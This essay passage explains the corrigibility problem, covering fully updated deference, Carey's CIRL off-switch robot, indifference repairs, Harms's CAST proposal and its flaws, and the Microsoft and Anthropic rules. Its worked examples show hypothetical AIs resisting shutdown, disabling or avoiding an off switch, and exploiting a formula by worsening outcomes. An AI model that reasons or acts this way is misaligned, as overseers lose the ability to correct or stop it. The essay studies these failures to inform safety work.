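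Now suppose the owner makes the wrong decision 20% of the time. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4, which is still better than acting. But if the robot learns enough to be 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting only 7.5, so what it has learned gives it a reason to disable the switch.

MIRI calls the general difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about what people want and might study them closely to find out, but once it knows the colour, it has nothing left to learn from them.

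An AI may not even wait until it has finished learning. Imagine one that considers three utility functions equally likely and believes that people know which is right:

| Option | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Act now on the average of the three | 0.4 |
| Shut down and leave the matter to people | 0.6 |
| Watch people until the answer is clear, then act | 0.95 |

If the first two options were the only ones, the AI would shut down willingly. Because it can foresee the third, it has a reason to resist shutdown today. The designers could try to convince it that watching people would teach it nothing, but then it would have no reason to think people know better, and so no reason to defer to them.

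I think people don't need to be able to correct an AI if its prior is good. An AI that learns their true values and then stops deferring to them will do what they want, and probably do it better than they could. People need to be able to correct an AI if its prior or its method of learning is wrong, because it may then become confident of something false and see their attempts to stop it as mistakes.

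### An off switch for a faulty robot

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, works through such a case. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the framework behind the off-switch result. His game is abstract, but we can illustrate it with a robot that can serve a guest either a dish with nuts or a plain one. The plain dish is worth 1. The nut dish is worth 2 if the guest has no allergy and −50 if she does, and the two cases are equally likely. The guest knows whether she is allergic and tells the robot what to do.

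There is a 10% chance that the robot's reward function contains a sign error, so that it scores the nut dish at 54 when the guest is allergic. A robot with this error ranks the nut dish first whether or not she has an allergy, so it serves that dish whatever she says. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and the guest is allergic, which adds an average loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. The other 95% of cases can contribute at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the robot does more harm than good on average, however cleverly the guest chooses her orders.

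Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it. The order to stop only tells the robot about the allergy, and the robot thinks the allergy makes the dish better. Carey then tries several repairs:

| Repair | What happens |
|---|---|
| Hard-code the robot to stop when told | Works, with an average score of 0.9 |
| The same, but the robot can avoid the place where the switch works | The faulty robot avoids it |
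| Pay the robot a large reward for stopping | Even a sound robot stops and does nothing useful |
| Pay it exactly what it would have earned by continuing | Works if avoiding the switch costs the robot a little, fails if it gains a little |

The last repair is a simple form of "indifference", an approach that Armstrong also favoured for agents whose values have to change. It fails here if the agent gains even a tiny benefit from dismantling the switch, such as reusing its parts.

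Carey's worked examples all use a sign error, but he says that a trivial change to them would produce the same trouble from a wrong prior. If the robot starts out certain that nobody has allergies, it takes an order to stop as a slip of the tongue. The theorems about deference don't apply to such a robot because they assume that it draws the right conclusions from what people do.

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* accepts this as a real problem but notes that any method can fail if implemented wrongly. That is fair, and Carey did choose numbers that make the failure severe, but an off switch exists for cases in which something else has already gone wrong. Carey recommends systems that obey a shutdown command as long as one small, verified module works, so that safety doesn't require the whole prior and reward function to be correct.

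*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a similar approach. It separates safety from the reward for doing tasks, ranks safety higher, and proves that the higher-ranked terms still take priority when the system only approximates them. It also proves that no general procedure can verify whether an arbitrary hacked agent is safe, though checks over a limited number of steps are possible.

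### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, would make corrigibility the goal itself instead of hoping that it follows from uncertainty about values. He set out this proposal, *CAST* ("Corrigibility as Singular Target"), in a series of posts in June 2024. A corrigible agent, in his sense, sees itself as a possibly flawed tool and tries to help its principal, the people it answers to, find and fix its flaws. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) presents this approach as an alternative to loading values into an AI. Such an agent would keep itself running only to the extent that doing so helped its principal stay in control.

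Harms gives two main reasons to prefer this target. First, it is much simpler than human values, so training is more likely to hit it. Second, a near miss might be recoverable, because a mostly corrigible agent will let people make it more corrigible. An agent whose values are mostly human has no such tendency and may defend the part it got wrong. In terms of the toy calculation at the start of this section, Harms is trying to raise the 20%.

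He also thinks corrigibility should be the *only* final goal. An agent that also wants to protect the environment has a reason to resist anyone who might make it stop. Bayesian Investor takes the same view in *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024), mainly as a way to buy time while the risk from AI is acute.

Seth Herd, another alignment researcher, focuses on the related idea of AI that follows instructions. He isn't sure this is the better idea, but he expects developers to choose it by default, because companies that sell assistants already want them to do what customers ask.

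### Whether the simpler goal is really simple

The exchange about pink cars under the Arbital entry suggested that even limited requests, such as telling an AI to pause, might need complex values. An AI that shut down its original hardware while a hidden copy kept running elsewhere would have paused in one sense.

Harms's own example has the same feature. When his corrigible agent fetches a cup of coffee, it checks that the cup won't burn anyone and that nobody will mind the coffee being moved. The agent needs to know a lot about what people care about, but it can use this simply as knowledge for interpreting the request, as language models already do. The complexity is then in the world model, w, and the goal only has to specify how to use it. So a limited task may need complex values somewhere in the system without needing them as final goals. The goal still has to pick out "what my principal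 means" rather than "what my principal will approve of", and the same problem arose with welfare and ratings.

Yudkowsky has objected that concepts such as corrigibility are not part of ordinary human values, so a model trained on human text won't learn them the way it learns about kindness. Others reply that people discuss these concepts constantly. Employment contracts, military law and advice to new managers often cover when to obey, when to check first and how to take correction. I think the reply is right that human text covers the concept, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about motive, because human text contains very few characters who value being corrected for its own sake. A good employee accepts being overruled because she wants to keep her job or believes in the organisation, and she would resist if somebody tried to change what she cares about.

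*CAST* itself lists the possibility that corrigibility is "anti-natural", in which case almost-corrigible agents would become less corrigible over time. Harms did not know whether such agents would become more or less corrigible.

In November 2025 he published a list of serious flaws in the proposal. He had tried to define a person's power mathematically, as how much better things go, judged by some set of values, when the person acts on those values than when they act on others. The formula subtracted one term from another, and he had not noticed that an AI could raise its score by making the outcome in the subtracted term terrible. That term described the ordinary case in which people's actions match their values, so the AI would have had a reason to ruin the world in the situation it was most likely to meet. As with Carey's robot, a minus sign was enough to make the goal dangerous, even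 though this goal was short.

Harms also became less confident that developers could recover from building an AI that is only nearly corrigible. Two agents can be almost equally corrigible but work very differently, so the last improvement might require building a different kind of mind. Once developers have fixed every fault they can see, they also have nothing to guide further fixes, even though faults may remain that appear only in new situations. He still considered corrigibility a better target than human values.

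There is little experimental evidence either way. When Robert Wiblin interviewed Harms in October 2025, Harms knew of essentially no benchmarks, training runs or papers that had tested the idea.

Corrigibility also leaves moral judgment to the principal. If the principal ordered a biological weapon, an AI with good values of its own would refuse, but Harms's agent would build it after checking repeatedly that the principal understood the consequences. Harms concedes that this is the proposal's greatest weakness and says such an AI should answer only to wise representatives.

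### Two companies' answers

Companies now have to choose between these aims when they write rules for their models. THE Journal reported in September 2026 that Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft would require models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used it in training. The draft is closer to Harms's proposal than most published rules are, but it still ranks several aims instead of setting a single one.

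The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 also prioritizes human oversight for now. It asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct or stop it, but doesn't require complete obedience. Claude may refuse to help with something it finds wrong and say why, as a conscientious objector would, but it may not lie, sabotage or escape to get its way. Anthropic also wants Claude to have good values of its own, which may prevent a disaster if the commitment to oversight fails. Oversight, in turn, lets people correct those values if they turn out to be flawed.

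The double insurance of good values and corrigibility depends on the two failing independently. If each had an independent 10% chance of failing, both would fail only 1% of the time. Harms objects that in an AI with mixed goals they do affect each other, because an AI that cares about outcomes has a reason to resist correction whenever it thinks the correction will make things worse. Slightly wrong values could then lead the AI to resist the correction meant to fix them. On the other hand, an AI with no values except corrigibility has no other safeguard if the wrong person gives the orders.
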